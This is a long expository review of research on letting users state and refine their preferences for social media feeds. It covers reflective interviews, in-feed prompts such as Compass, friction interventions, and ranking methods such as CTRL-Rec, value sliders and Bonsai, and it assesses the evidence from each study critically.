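Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an uncertainty of 0.2, while 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.9. The system asks the user about the most uncertain recording, adds the answer to its data and repeats this until no recording is too uncertain.

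Blair and colleagues ran two small studies, allowing only one pass through each loop to save time. In the apple game, 21 people spent an average of 16 minutes in the dialogue and then judged 50 recordings. The system predicted their judgements with 68% accuracy, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A similar system that used examples and explanations but skipped the reflective questions scored 59%. In the second study, the researchers asked nine people whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Accuracy was 65% with the reflective questions and 53% without them.

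A simpler method, a small neural network trained on 30 of each person's judgements, did better in the crash study, reaching 79% accuracy. It scored only 59% in the apple game, where people disagreed more about what "respectful" meant. The reflective dialogue therefore seems most useful when people differ a lot and have time to judge only a few examples. Preferences about feeds may well fit that description, but nobody in these studies judged a feed. The dialogue system ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current language models, so a newer version might be more accurate.

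### Giving a reason for disliking a post

Alice could also explain her preferences post by post, inside the feed. *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2026) is a modified version of the Bluesky app built for this purpose. It keeps a list of the user's explicit preferences and ranks posts by a fixed formula based on that list. A language model labels the topics of posts and suggests rules, but it does not score posts, and its rules take effect only if the user accepts them.

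Seven people tried an early version with filters for keywords and authors. They often knew what they meant but could not find a word for it. One wanted less politics but couldn't think of keywords that would catch it, so they resorted to pushing down particular authors.

Goyal and colleagues then built three versions of the controls, each including everything in the previous one, and had ten people try all three in a session of about 75 minutes. The last two columns show how many of the ten agreed with each statement.

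| Version | What users could do | "I trust its interpretation" | "The controls interfere with reading" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | Choose sources and rate posts on a four-level scale | 8 | 1 |
| Buttons and filters | Also filter by keyword or author, type requests, and see and edit their stored preferences | 6 | 3 |
| Full set | Also match posts by meaning, pick out a topic within a post, set numeric weights, see why a post appeared and undo changes | 9 | 5 |

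Buttons let people say that they disliked a post but not why, and the system often inferred the wrong reason. One participant asked to see less of some posts because they couldn't read the language. The system inferred that this person disliked art and design.

Filters let people give a reason, but only in words that a post might contain. One participant typed a request for academic papers, and the system turned it into the keyword "academic", which few papers would contain.

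The most useful addition in the full set was a small feature that displayed each post's topics as clickable labels, so a person could react to part of a post. One participant saw a post labelled with both Elon Musk and podcasts, and asked for more of one and less of the other.

Four people found one of the simpler versions more demanding than a version with more controls, mostly because they had to keep correcting its mistakes. One participant complained of having to choose numeric weights more or less at random, while another missed the weights when they were gone, because pressing plus or minus was easier than thinking of the right word.

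Six of the ten participants wanted more variety, more balance or a few surprises, but none of the versions let people ask for a mix, because every control acted on one kind of post at a time. One participant wanted the system to ignore their preferences about 10% of the time.

Participants also expected their quick reactions to cause trouble later. Pressing a button in a moment of irritation stores a preference, and the list gradually fills with entries the person no longer agrees with. Goyal and colleagues call this *preference debt*. Several participants planned to clean up the list every week or two.

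The scores in the table are a poor guide to which version is best. Only ten people took part, most of them from science and technology, and everyone started with the buttons. Half then tried the filters before the full set, and the other half tried the full set first. In both groups, most people preferred whichever of the two they had tried first. The participants' accounts of what went wrong are better evidence because they describe specific failures that the researchers could observe.

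### When the interviewer suggests the answer

An interviewer that offers examples may lead people to state wishes they don't have. Suppose Alice says she wants science, and the interviewer asks whether she would like astronomy, animals or new inventions. She says astronomy because it is first on the list, and her feed fills with posts about astronomy.

The studies give some support to this worry. Popowski and colleagues often saw participants repeat the interviewer's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them, and accept that people partly construct their preferences during the interview. Blair and colleagues identified five people in the apple game who reconsidered what "respectful" meant after seeing the system's suggestions. In terms of Li and colleagues' formula, the questions were changing *f*, which they were supposed to measure.

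In at least one case, the interview produced a clearly bad result. A participant in the earlier interview study had asked for positive posts that would help them enjoy life, learn, and discover new places and ideas. The interview led to a rubric of about 170 words on fashion, including the inner workings of high-fashion workshops. The participant preferred the feed based on their original description because it was more positive.

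Participants, including those who later disliked their feeds, had generally approved the additions to their rubrics. Popowski and colleagues take the approval as a sign that the added preferences were real and blame the system for giving them the wrong weight. But people may also approve a suggestion because it sounds reasonable and refusing takes effort. Asking for consent before adding a rule, as Pilot does, only partly protects against adding rules people don't really want.

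The stronger evidence against the objection comes from people's ratings of real posts. On average, they rated the interview feeds higher than the feeds built from their own descriptions. If the interviewer had only added things they didn't care about to their requests, the interview feeds should have been no better. However, people rated the posts shortly after the interview. If the interviewer had talked Alice into astronomy, she might still like an astronomy feed half an hour later.

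The interview seems to have changed how people judged posts. People who were interviewed gave lower ratings even to the feed built from their own first description. The odds of a higher rating for these posts were about 1.36 times as great among people who had received only written guidance. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people think harder about what they wanted, which is what a tool for reflection is meant to do. But a person who had absorbed someone else's standards would also become harder to please. The apple game leaves the same doubt, because participants talked with the system before they gave the judgements it had to predict.

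Removing the examples might also remove the benefit. The written guidance raised much the same considerations as the interviewer but had no examples tailored to the person's feed, and it did not help. The experiment can't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the back-and-forth.

A suggestion can also help someone recognise a preference they already had. Alice might never think to ask for history, but see at once that she wants it when somebody mentions it. It matters most that she could easily have said no. In the earlier study, people who ended up preferring their interview feed were often good at saying they had no preference on questions that didn't interest them. Popowski and colleagues recommend presenting suggestions as provisional and letting people change their answers after they see some posts.

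Researchers could test the objection by choosing the interviewer's examples at random. If people usually asked for whichever topic the interviewer had offered, such as astronomy or animals, the interviewer would be supplying much of the preference. Asking everyone again a week later would show whether they still wanted what they had asked for.

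## Prompting people to reflect while they scroll

An interview takes place once, before the person has seen the feed it will produce. Barua and colleagues designed Compass, their browser extension for YouTube Shorts, to spread the questions out over normal viewing. The user starts with a short title, such as "science facts", and chooses "See More" or "Avoid". A language model turns the title into a rubric of up to five bullet points, each no more than ten words. From then on, Compass places short prompts, called *in-situ reflections*, in the feed so that the user can work out the details while watching.

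### What Alice sees

Suppose Alice has asked for more science facts. One evening she watches several game clips in a row, realises that they have drawn her in, and presses "dislike" on the latest one. Any like or dislike can trigger a suggested preference. A language model uses the video's description, channel and tags to propose a topic of two or three words that is slightly broader than the video. Alice sees a suggestion to avoid "Video Games". If she accepts it, Compass adds it to her list and starts filtering out matching clips.

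Later, Compass cannot confidently match a clip about human culture to Alice's science facts, so it asks whether she wants more videos like it. She says yes, and the rubric expands to include facts about human culture. When Compass is confident that a clip matches, it shows only a small label, which she can open if she thinks the match is wrong.

In Barua and colleagues' example, a reminder occasionally appears in Alice's feed and leads to a summary of how one of her preferences has affected what she sees. Her science preference has brought her ten matching videos in the past 48 hours, many of them about the humanities. This prompts her to add a bullet point for history.

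Compass also occasionally shows her an overview of everything she has been watching, whether or not she asked for it. The overview groups her videos into categories, such as sitcoms, traditional crafts and astronomy, and suggests new preferences to go with them. A language model writes the suggestions, with instructions to propose broad topics she has not mentioned but would probably enjoy.

Alice can choose how often prompts appear. Compass also changes the feed in the background, by simulating engagement and by adding and removing videos.

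### How an answer changes the rubric

YouTube loads a queue of upcoming videos in advance, so Compass has a little time to examine each one. A language model writes a description based on the video's title, tags, other details and three still images. Compass then scores how similar the description is to Alice's preference by comparing lists of numbers, much as X does when it retrieves posts. A score above a threshold counts as a match, and one close to the threshold as uncertain.

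The thresholds in the study ranged from 0.40 to 0.46. Suppose the threshold is 0.43, a clip about volcanoes scores 0.60 and a make-up tutorial scores 0.10. Alice would almost certainly call the first one science and the second one not, so Compass would learn very little from asking her. She might or might not call a culture clip that scores 0.42 science, so her answer would help show what she counts as science.

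Lewis and Gale described this method, called uncertainty sampling, in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (1994), and the dialogue system for defining "respectful" behaviour used the same idea. Lewis and Gale also noted that software relying on a single classifier can underestimate its uncertainty and so fail to ask when it should. In the Compass study, nobody got a question about a borderline match for an "Avoid" preference. Barua and colleagues think they probably set the threshold too strictly, and people had also written fewer "Avoid" preferences.

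Each answer becomes an example attached to the preference, and a language model uses it to update the rubric. The model can add bullet points and edit or delete its own, but it cannot change or delete any that the user wrote. If Alice types "History Facts", that line stays until she removes it, whatever she later says about individual clips.

Barua and colleagues tested how well this works on 408 pairs of preferences and videos that participants had labelled as relevant or not. They measured accuracy with F1, a standard score on which 1 is perfect. Preferences with a rubric scored 0.675, rising to 0.731 with two example videos. Preferences with only a title scored higher, at 0.762, rising to 0.792 with two examples. The rubric lowered accuracy most when the title was broad. For "lifestyle", it included stress management and sleep, which the person may not have meant. They kept the rubric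 anyway because it gives people something to read and correct. Its value therefore depends on whether it helps people think about what they want.

### The field study

Barua and colleagues tested Compass on 15 people, all but one aged 18 to 24, recruited through personal contacts and word of mouth. Eight used Compass and seven used a simpler baseline. Both versions let people write preferences on a separate page and filtered out videos they wanted to avoid. The baseline put no prompts in the feed, and it steered YouTube towards a "See More" preference only when the person created it or pressed a button. Participants used their own computers for up to five 30-minute sessions over ten days.

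| Measure | Compass | Baseline | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinements to preferences, per person | 11.50 | 0.14 | Yes (p = 0.001) |
| Videos matching a "See More" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% | Yes (p = 0.001) |
| Videos matching an "Avoid" preference | 6.5% | 19.0% | No (p = 0.082) |
| Watch time spent on those videos | 6.9% | 16.7% | No (p = 0.165) |
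| Feeling of control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 | Yes (p = 0.032) |
| Scrolling with a purpose | Higher | Lower | No |
| Time well spent | Higher | Lower | No |
| Awareness of what they were consuming | Same | Same | No |
| Usability (out of 100) | 84.1 | 83.2 | No |

People refined their preferences far more often when the option appeared in their feed. Compass users made 92 refinements, 73 of them while browsing. Baseline users created about as many preferences per person but made only one refinement in total. One baseline user forgot the system existed, describing it as "out of sight, out of mind".

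However, most of these refinements were very small. In 76 of the 92, the person marked a video as a good or bad example of a preference. Only ten changed any wording, and the other six paused or resumed a preference. Only Compass let people mark examples. The gap is much smaller when those marks are excluded, with an average of 2.0 refinements per person with Compass and 0.14 with the baseline.

The feed content results are limited evidence about reflection, because Compass both prompted people and kept correcting the feed automatically. It ran an average of 21.5 background simulations per person, against 5.9 in the baseline, and inserted 107 videos directly. Barua and colleagues credit the simulations for much of the improvement. The timing supports their explanation, since Compass feeds matched people's preferences well from the start and then stayed level, while baseline feeds started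 much lower and gained about six percentage points per session. If people's refinements had been steadily improving the feed, the Compass feeds should have improved too.

The results for unwanted content are harder to interpret. Both versions hid videos that matched an "Avoid" preference, so a large difference between them was unlikely. Compass users did see less unwanted content on average, but with so few participants, the difference could be due to chance.

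The same caution applies to every null result in the table. A study of 15 people can detect only large differences, so it cannot show that Compass had no effect on how purposefully people scrolled, but it provides no good evidence of an effect either. The higher rating for control is also fairly weak evidence, since it was the only one of four such ratings to reach significance.

The two groups were not well matched. Five of the seven baseline users said they spent more than two hours a day on social media, and none of the Compass users did. The researchers had assigned people to the two versions alternately, which could easily produce this imbalance with so few participants. Heavy users may find it harder to step back from a feed whatever software they use.

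### How people answered the prompts

Compass showed its users 506 prompts they could answer, or about 14 per session, not counting the periodic summaries. Roughly two-thirds were the small labels on confident matches, which left about five questions or suggestions per session.

| Prompt | Shown | Usable answer | Swiped past | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label on a confident match | 335 | 30 (9.0%) | 284 | 21 |
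| Question about an uncertain match | 104 | 35 (33.7%) | 67 | 2 |
| Suggested preference | 67 | 18 (26.9%) | 15 | 34 |
| **Total** | **506** | **83 (16.4%)** | **366** | **57** |

People swiped past 72.3% of the prompts. Barua and colleagues expected this and think it suits casual browsing. The similar usability scores fit that view. One Compass user said browsing felt mostly the same as usual and saw this as good.

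People gave usable answers to uncertain matches nearly four times as often as to confident ones. Barua and colleagues take this as a sign that people respond more readily when the system shows that a match is uncertain. But the researchers had made the labels on confident matches less noticeable, and people had to open a label before they could respond, so the difference could come from the design of the prompts.

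They also found that the share of prompts people rejected fell by about 3.2 percentage points per session, and suggest that Compass was getting more accurate. If so, people should also have confirmed more prompts, but the share they confirmed hardly changed. The share they swiped past rose by about 3.8 points per session, although this could be due to chance. Some people may have stopped bothering to correct mistakes.

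Compass users pressed YouTube's "like" and "dislike" buttons significantly more often than baseline users did. Barua and colleagues think this is because a press immediately brought up a suggested preference, whereas YouTube's own response is delayed and hard to notice.

### Evidence that people reflected

The main evidence that Compass made people more reflective comes from interviews, in which users said they felt more mindful of what they were watching, more aware of the time and more present. But in forms they filled in after each session, they reported no more awareness of what they were consuming than baseline users did.

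This mismatch may have arisen because the forms were too crude to pick up a real change, and it's also unclear whether ratings like these capture reflection at all. But the interviews could also have exaggerated the change. The interviewers' guide for Compass users included a question about whether the updates had helped them reflect on their experience. Baseline users had seen no updates, so their guide had no such question. Participants who knew the researchers, or had friends who did, may also have wanted to give an encouraging answer.

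A third group with automatic corrections but no prompts would help researchers see what the prompts added. The existing study shows that people will make small adjustments to their preferences if prompted, but not that they thought harder about what they wanted.

Many of the preferences people added were reactions to what they had just seen. One person created a preference for "Malcolm in the Middle" and another for "Beatles History" after related videos came up. Other preferences came from people's daily lives, such as restaurants in New York. People may add preferences like these sincerely but without much thought, and such quick additions could build up into the preference debt that worried Pilot's users.

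### Why people revised topics and little else

Participants in the two groups wrote 154 preferences. They asked for football, healthy recipes and Minecraft, and tried to avoid politics, pranks and "AI slop". Barua and colleagues found that people rarely wrote preferences about how varied their feeds were, how fast the videos came, or their own compulsive use. The overview of recent viewing was meant to encourage people to think about these things, but mostly failed to.

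Barua and colleagues suggest that prompts inside a feed draw people's attention to whatever is on the screen. That is plausible, but baseline users, who saw no such prompts, also wrote mainly about topics. People may think about feeds in terms of topics anyway, as the interview research on feeds found.

Compass also let them express little else. A preference consists of a title and a choice between more and less. The suggestions are short topic names, and the overview groups videos by theme. Alice could type "no more than twenty minutes of games", but Compass compares preferences with one video at a time, so it could not enforce a time limit. The feed interviewer avoided part of this problem by first asking people what the feed was for, a question missing from Compass's prompts.

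Showing people better topics may not solve the problem they have. If Alice regrets how long she watches, a feed full of excellent science clips could keep her there even longer. One participant said approvingly that Compass still gave them the "nice dopamine rush of finding something good". That rush may be a drawback for someone who wants to watch fewer videos, even though it benefits someone who wants better ones.

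### Prompting without getting in the way

Earlier studies found that much more insistent prompts changed behaviour. In *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues, 2020), 58 Oxford students took part in a six-week experiment on Facebook. One group had to type why they were opening the site. One to three minutes later, a banner reminded them of their reason and slowly grew across the screen until they pressed a snooze button.

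In the group with reminders, median daily time on the site fell from 27 minutes to 15, and people scrolled 42% less. Daily visits fell from about 29 to 11, and were still at about 10 in the two weeks after the reminders stopped. Some participants said they had got into the habit of asking themselves why they were opening Facebook, which is closer to evidence of reflection than a tap on a video is.

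The reminders were also annoying. They appeared even when someone only wanted to send a message, and people sometimes typed nonsense to get rid of them. One participant described staying on the site "just out of spite". Participants disagreed about whether the reminders made them feel more in control. Lyngs and colleagues measured Facebook use only on laptops. Most people in this group said the reminders changed how they divided their use between laptop and phone, so the true reduction may have been smaller.

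Forcing people to respond to every post causes similar trouble. For *Design Frictions on Social Media*, Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer (2024) gave 30 students a mock feed of 30 posts. Half of them could scroll freely, while the others had to choose a reaction or press "not interested" before seeing the next post. Those who had to respond remembered the posts much better, scoring 2.89 against 1.20 on a test where zero means guessing. But they also spent more than twice as long on the feed, which might explain why they remembered more. Eight of these 15 students found it frustrating, and only three wanted other apps to work this way. Ruiz and colleagues suggest asking for a reaction every five to ten posts instead.

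Compass avoids most of this frustration by letting people ignore it, but the people who most need a prompt may ignore it too. In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) studied 104 people who used TikTok, Instagram, Facebook or YouTube Shorts over seven days. After 15 minutes of continuous scrolling, their phones showed a pop-up suggesting a break, gradually covered the screen with dark spots, or vibrated more and more strongly, with the prompt chosen at random each time.

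The typical person stopped scrolling seven seconds after the pop-up, 28 seconds after the vibrations began and 56 seconds after the spots began. People with low self-control stopped sooner with the pop-up than with the vibrations, while the two worked about equally well for people with high self-control. Meinhardt and colleagues had expected gentler methods to have advantages, but they warn that moving towards subtle designs could fail the people who struggle most.

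The comparison somewhat favours the pop-up, because people notice it at once, while the other two methods take time to have an effect. Somebody can also close an app because a message prompted them to, without thinking about what they want from it, so stopping is not the same as reflecting. Even so, the result is a problem for Compass. If the gap between behaviour and preference comes largely from impulsive scrolling, the people with the widest gap may be the ones who swipe past an unobtrusive question.

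A prompt can also cut the time people spend without making them feel more capable of managing it. In *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues (2026) randomly gave half of 70 iPhone users an app with full-screen reminders. Users chose their own time limits and the tone of the messages, and could always dismiss a reminder and carry on. People given the reminders spent about 29 minutes less per day on the social media app they found most problematic. But they reported no significant gain in confidence that they could regulate their use, and their scores on a questionnaire about addictive social media use didn't fall significantly.

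People will put up with interruptions for months if they have chosen them. In *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) analysed records from 1,039 users of one sec. When users try to open an app they have selected, one sec makes them wait, normally for six seconds, and then asks whether they still want to open it. Over an average of 13.4 weeks, people tried to open the selected apps less often, and when they did try, they became more likely to go ahead. Haliburton and colleagues interpret this as more intentional use, although people might also have got used to the pause and started clicking through it.

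These users had installed the app themselves and were still using it when the researchers recruited them, so the data leave out people who had stopped using it. Even these users turned the pauses off for a while at times. Their use of the chosen apps seemed to rise while the pauses were off and fell again soon after they turned them back on.

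## Turning a stated wish into a ranking

Whether Alice expresses a wish in an interview or by answering a prompt, software has to turn it into a ranking of posts. If she asks for more science, it is still unclear whether a dull science clip should appear above a brilliant game clip.

Researchers have tried four ways of turning a stated wish into a ranking: adding the request to the platform's own score, sorting posts by the values they express, building a separate feed, and steering the platform's feed from outside by imitating the user's behaviour. Some of these can bring in posts that the platform would not have selected, while others can only reorder the posts it did.

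### Adding the request to the platform's score

CTRL-Rec, the system built by Carroll and colleagues, keeps the standard ranking formula and adds one term:

score(u, i, r) = score_base(u, i) + w_control · v(u, i, r)

Here score_base is the platform's usual weighted sum of predictions, and *r* is the user's request in ordinary words. The function *v* estimates how satisfied user *u* would be with item *i*, given that request. The weight w_control sets how much the request counts. The formula keeps the engagement predictions because people state only a small part of what they want. Alice may never mention that she likes short clips, but her behaviour can show it.

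A language model could estimate *v* by reading an item and rating how well it fits the request. But a large platform would need billions of these ratings each time someone types a new request, so CTRL-Rec does the slow computation in advance.

Carroll and colleagues trained it on films from MovieLens, a public dataset with about 32 million ratings of 87,000 films. One language model invented requests that people might make, ranging from vague moods to strict conditions, such as 1990s horror without zombies. Another model rated how well randomly chosen films fitted these requests. This produced 220,000 examples, which the researchers used to train two embedding models (models that turn text into lists of numbers). The two models learn to reproduce the ratings:

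v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(i)

The model *f* produces a list of numbers for the user and request, and *g* produces one for the item. The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Suppose each list has two numbers, one for science and one for humour. Alice's request has the list (0.9, 0.1), a volcano clip has (0.8, 0.3), and a game clip has (0.1, 0.9). The volcano clip scores 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75, and the game clip scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Real lists are much longer, and their numbers rarely have such clear meanings.

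The platform can calculate *g* for every item in advance. When Alice types a request, the platform needs only one new embedding, *f*, and some quick multiplication. Carroll and colleagues estimate that, with ten million items and 1,000 people making requests at once, this method would be at least 100 million times more efficient than having a language model rate every item. It is fast enough to use at the retrieval stage, so a request could bring in science clips that Alice's usual candidates did not include.

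### Testing requests on films

Carroll and colleagues first ran a *reachability* test, which measures how far a control can move someone's recommendations. They picked pairs of people at random from the MovieLens data and tried to make one person's top ten films resemble the other's. They tested genre and decade filters with and without written requests. A language model stood in for the user, comparing the current list with the target and rewriting its request up to three times.

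The filters alone closed much of the gap. Adding requests closed about 30% of the remaining gap for pairs with similar recommendations, and up to 45% for pairs with less similar ones. The test shows what requests can do when the person writing them can see the ideal list, which Alice doesn't have.

The researchers then studied 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each participant spent eight minutes looking for films with filters alone and eight minutes with filters and written requests, in varying order.

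| Measure | With requests | Filters only | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to control (out of 7) | 5.4 | 4.4 | Yes |
| Able to express preferences (out of 7) | 6.2 | 3.2 | Yes |
| Satisfied with recommendations (out of 7) | 5.7 | 4.9 | Yes |
| Took a lot of effort (out of 7) | 3.6 | 3.4 | No |
| Share of films marked "Interested" | 16% | 14% | No |
| Share of films already watched | 5% | 15% | Yes |

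The improvement in self-expression is the clearest result (p = 0.0002). The results for control and satisfaction only just reached significance (both p = 0.046), and participants could see which version had the new feature.

Carroll and colleagues treat "Interested" clicks as engagement and conclude that requests did not reduce it. But their study had 19 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate drop. Clicking "Interested" is also closer to stating a preference than to the behaviour feeds usually learn from, because participants didn't have to watch the film.

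Films are also easier to handle than social media posts. Language models were probably trained on a lot of text about well-known films, whereas a feed constantly receives new posts that no model was trained on. CTRL-Rec worked from written summaries, so it didn't have to interpret video. People also choose a film fairly deliberately, while someone scrolling through short clips decides in a second or two. The study shows that people like being able to ask for films in their own words, but it cannot show how well the method would work in Alice's feed.

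### How much should a request count?

The formula doesn't specify how large w_control should be. Carroll and colleagues found that adding the request score directly to the engagement score worked poorly, probably because the two sets of scores had very different spreads. They got better results by ranking the films once by engagement and once by request, then combining the two ranks.

Suppose Alice has asked for science, and the platform has three videos to put in order. Video A is a game clip, B is a volcano clip and C is part of a physics lecture. By predicted engagement, the order is A, B, C. By fit with her request, it is B, C, A. With a weight of *w* on the request, each video's combined rank is:

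(1 − w) × engagement rank + w × request rank

The video with the lowest result goes first.

| | A (game clip) | B (volcano clip) | C (physics lecture) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | A, B, C |
| Request rank | 3 | 1 | 2 | B, C, A |
| Combined, w = 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.8 | A, B, C |
| Combined, w = 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | B, A, C |
| Combined, w = 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 | B, C, A |

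With a weight of 0.2, Alice gets the same order as if she had made no request. The platform could truthfully tell her that it uses her request, but she could reasonably conclude that the control does nothing. The order changes only when the weight passes one-third or two-thirds. The lecture stays below the volcano clip at every weight because the clip is ahead on both lists, so if Alice wants lectures most, she has to change her request.

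The right order for the three videos depends on what the feed is for, not on anything about the videos themselves, so choosing the weight means choosing a ranking goal. At 0.2, the feed mainly shows Alice what she is likely to watch, while at 0.9 it mainly shows her what she asked for.

If a platform A/B tests this weight and keeps the value that brings people back most often, engagement will determine how far Alice's request can move her feed away from engagement-based ranking. A platform that instead asked people whether their time was well spent might choose a higher weight, because readers in Khambatta and colleagues' study felt better about the time they spent on "ideal" articles.

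Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could let users set the weight themselves, but Alice would find the number hard to interpret. In the example, raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 doesn't change the ranking, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 moves the game clip from second place to last.

The effect of a weight also depends on how many items there are. In the Letterboxd study, the weight on the request was 0.995. Assuming engagement got the remaining 0.005, one place on the request list counted as much as 199 places on the engagement list. Engagement would hardly matter with three videos, but with 87,000 films, a lead of 19,900 places by engagement would cancel out a lead of 100 places by request.

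Combining ranks also discards the size of the differences between clips. The game clip would have the same engagement rank whether it was slightly more engaging than the volcano clip or ten times more engaging.

A weighted total works for requests that are a matter of degree, such as "more science", but it cannot enforce "never show me war films", because a war film with a high enough engagement rank could still reach the top. That request needs a filter that removes war films. Carroll and colleagues mention filtering as an alternative to their formula.

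### Ranking by values

A platform can also let people choose which values their feed promotes. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 19 values that Epstein and colleagues used to study feeds on X. The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged them in a circle with compatible values close together and conflicting ones, such as caring and achievement, opposite each other.

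A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, according to how strongly the post supports it. The user sets a slider for each value between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more). The system multiplies each of the post's scores by the matching slider and adds up the results. If Alice sets caring to 1 and achievement to −0.5, a post that scores 4 on caring and 2 on achievement gets 4 − 1 = 3. Engagement affects the order only when two posts tie, so the weight on the request, as in the earlier example, is 1.

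Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by one of their values. In their first experiment, 141 American users of X filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers then took about 270 posts from each person's feed and made two lists of 20, one ranked by a value that mattered to that person and one in X's usual order. In each of four rounds, participants picked the list they thought had more posts reflecting the value. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and 37% were right in all four rounds.

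Some values were much easier to spot than others. People recognised feeds ranked by caring 90% of the time, but did no better than chance when the value was avoiding upsetting others. A feed may contain few posts that clearly express such a value, and people may also disagree about which ones do. Human raters who labelled posts for an earlier study differed from the average of the other raters by about one point on the seven-point scale. The language model's labels were slightly closer to the average.

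In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. Moving still more sliders made little further difference. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that people quickly lose track of how several settings combine.

Among the 47 people who could use all 19 sliders, the new order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average correlation of 0.06 (1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. But shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation close to zero, so the result shows that the sliders changed the feed a great deal but not whether they improved it. The recognition tests have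 a similar limit, since people can recognise a feed without preferring it.

### A library of 78 values

Nineteen values may not cover everything people care about. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) gathered 145 values from six published lists, some about human values in general and others about social media. They kept the 111 that a reader could identify in a single post, then merged those that tended to appear together. The final library has 78 values, including wisdom, humour and tolerance.

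Alexandria is a browser extension for X. It silently scrolls through the user's feed to collect about 70 posts, and a language model labels each chosen value as absent (0), weakly present (1) or strongly present (2) in each post. The extension multiplies the labels by the user's weights, adds up the results for each post and sorts the posts by their totals. This takes five to ten seconds. When the researchers checked a sample of labels against human ratings, the model was right 81.2% of the time about whether a value was present.

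In interviews, 12 people tried one of the six lists and then the full library. Ten preferred the library, although everyone used it second, after some practice. One participant saw a lot of political posts after the first reranking, worked out which of the chosen values might have caused this, and adjusted the settings until the feed changed.

Kolluri and colleagues then gave 257 people either the full library or a single list. In a ten-minute session, people with the full library adjusted about 38 values on average, nearly half of the total. They also relied less on broad values. The weight on equality averaged 0.50 among people who had only the list that includes it, but 0.07 among people with the full library. The researchers suggest that people replaced equality with more precise values, such as tolerance or compassion. They may also have spread their attention over more options. The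 researchers recorded which values people chose, but not whether those choices improved their feeds. People in the other experiment had trouble recognising the effect of just a few sliders, so it is doubtful that anyone could predict the effect of 38.

Values also fit poorly when someone wants a particular topic. Alice wants science, and the closest option in Alexandria is "Knowledge, informativeness", which might also bring her financial news and guides to winning video games. Values work better for people who care more about a feed's character than its subjects. Someone who wants a kinder feed can turn up compassion without listing every topic on which people are unkind.

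Both systems only rerank posts that X has already selected, so a slider can't promote a value that none of those posts expresses. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues expect platforms could do better by applying values earlier, when choosing candidate posts. They also worry that users could shut out every value they dislike, and suggest that a platform might limit how far one person's settings can depart from everyone else's. The platform would then override part of what the user asked for to keep the feed more varied.

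### Building a separate feed

A tool can avoid the limits of the platform's selection by finding posts itself. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, describe a system that builds feeds for Bluesky in four steps:

1. **Planning.** The user describes the feed in ordinary language. A language model suggests places to look for posts, such as accounts, hashtags and existing feeds, and lists what to include or limit. The user can edit all of this.
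2. **Sourcing.** The system collects up to 100 recent posts from each source, then looks for new ones every 30 minutes.
3. **Curating.** A language model scores each post from 0 to 10 against the user's preferences. Posts that the user never wants to see get 0, and the system removes them.
4. **Ranking.** The system orders the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity. The user picks one of four presets, called Focused, Fresh, Balanced and Trending, which give these three measures different weights.

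The ranking step uses a weighted Borda count, a voting method that gives each post points for its place on each list. This amounts to averaging ranks, as in the example with Alice's three videos, except that here the user chooses the weights. The names of the presets give some idea of what they do.

Ranking by popularity brings other people's engagement back into the feed. Bonsai calculates popularity as likes plus three times reposts plus twice replies. Without reposts, a post with 10 likes and 20 replies scores 50, while one with 40 likes and no replies scores 40. A preset that favours popularity could therefore promote arguments, because they attract replies.

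Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Seven annotators then compared posts from 14 of these feeds with the users' written instructions. They rated 70% of the posts as relevant, 16% as not relevant and 7% as posts the system should have excluded. These ratings measure how well the feeds followed the instructions, but the users may have wanted things they didn't write down.

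Bonsai could make distinctions that a follow button cannot. One participant wanted researchers' posts about their work but not their posts about politics, and got a feed that separated the two. Another enjoyed liking and replying to posts without worrying about the effect on future recommendations, because Bonsai does not learn from the user's clicks.

However, it also has no behaviour to draw on when users can't put their preferences into words. One participant found it hard to describe their sense of humour. Others wanted to give examples of posts they liked without having to explain them. A platform's own ranking might pick up these tastes from a few weeks of scrolling.

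For six of the 15 people, the first feed fell short of what they wanted, and they either stopped using it or built another. One had asked for local people and accounts followed by the people they already followed. Bonsai had no data on where people lived and no way to suggest accounts through the user's network, but it built a feed anyway. The participant found it overwhelming because everything came from strangers. The software needs to tell users when it cannot meet a request. Otherwise, they may blame their own wording and keep rewriting instructions that could never work.

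The study had no comparison feed, and its participants were unusually likely to enjoy setting up software. It shows that people can build a feed from a written description in a few minutes and that some like the result. Most large platforms do not let outsiders replace the feed in this way.

### Steering a feed from outside

Compass, a browser extension by Barua and colleagues, works without YouTube's help. It influences YouTube's ranking by acting as if the user had already changed their habits.

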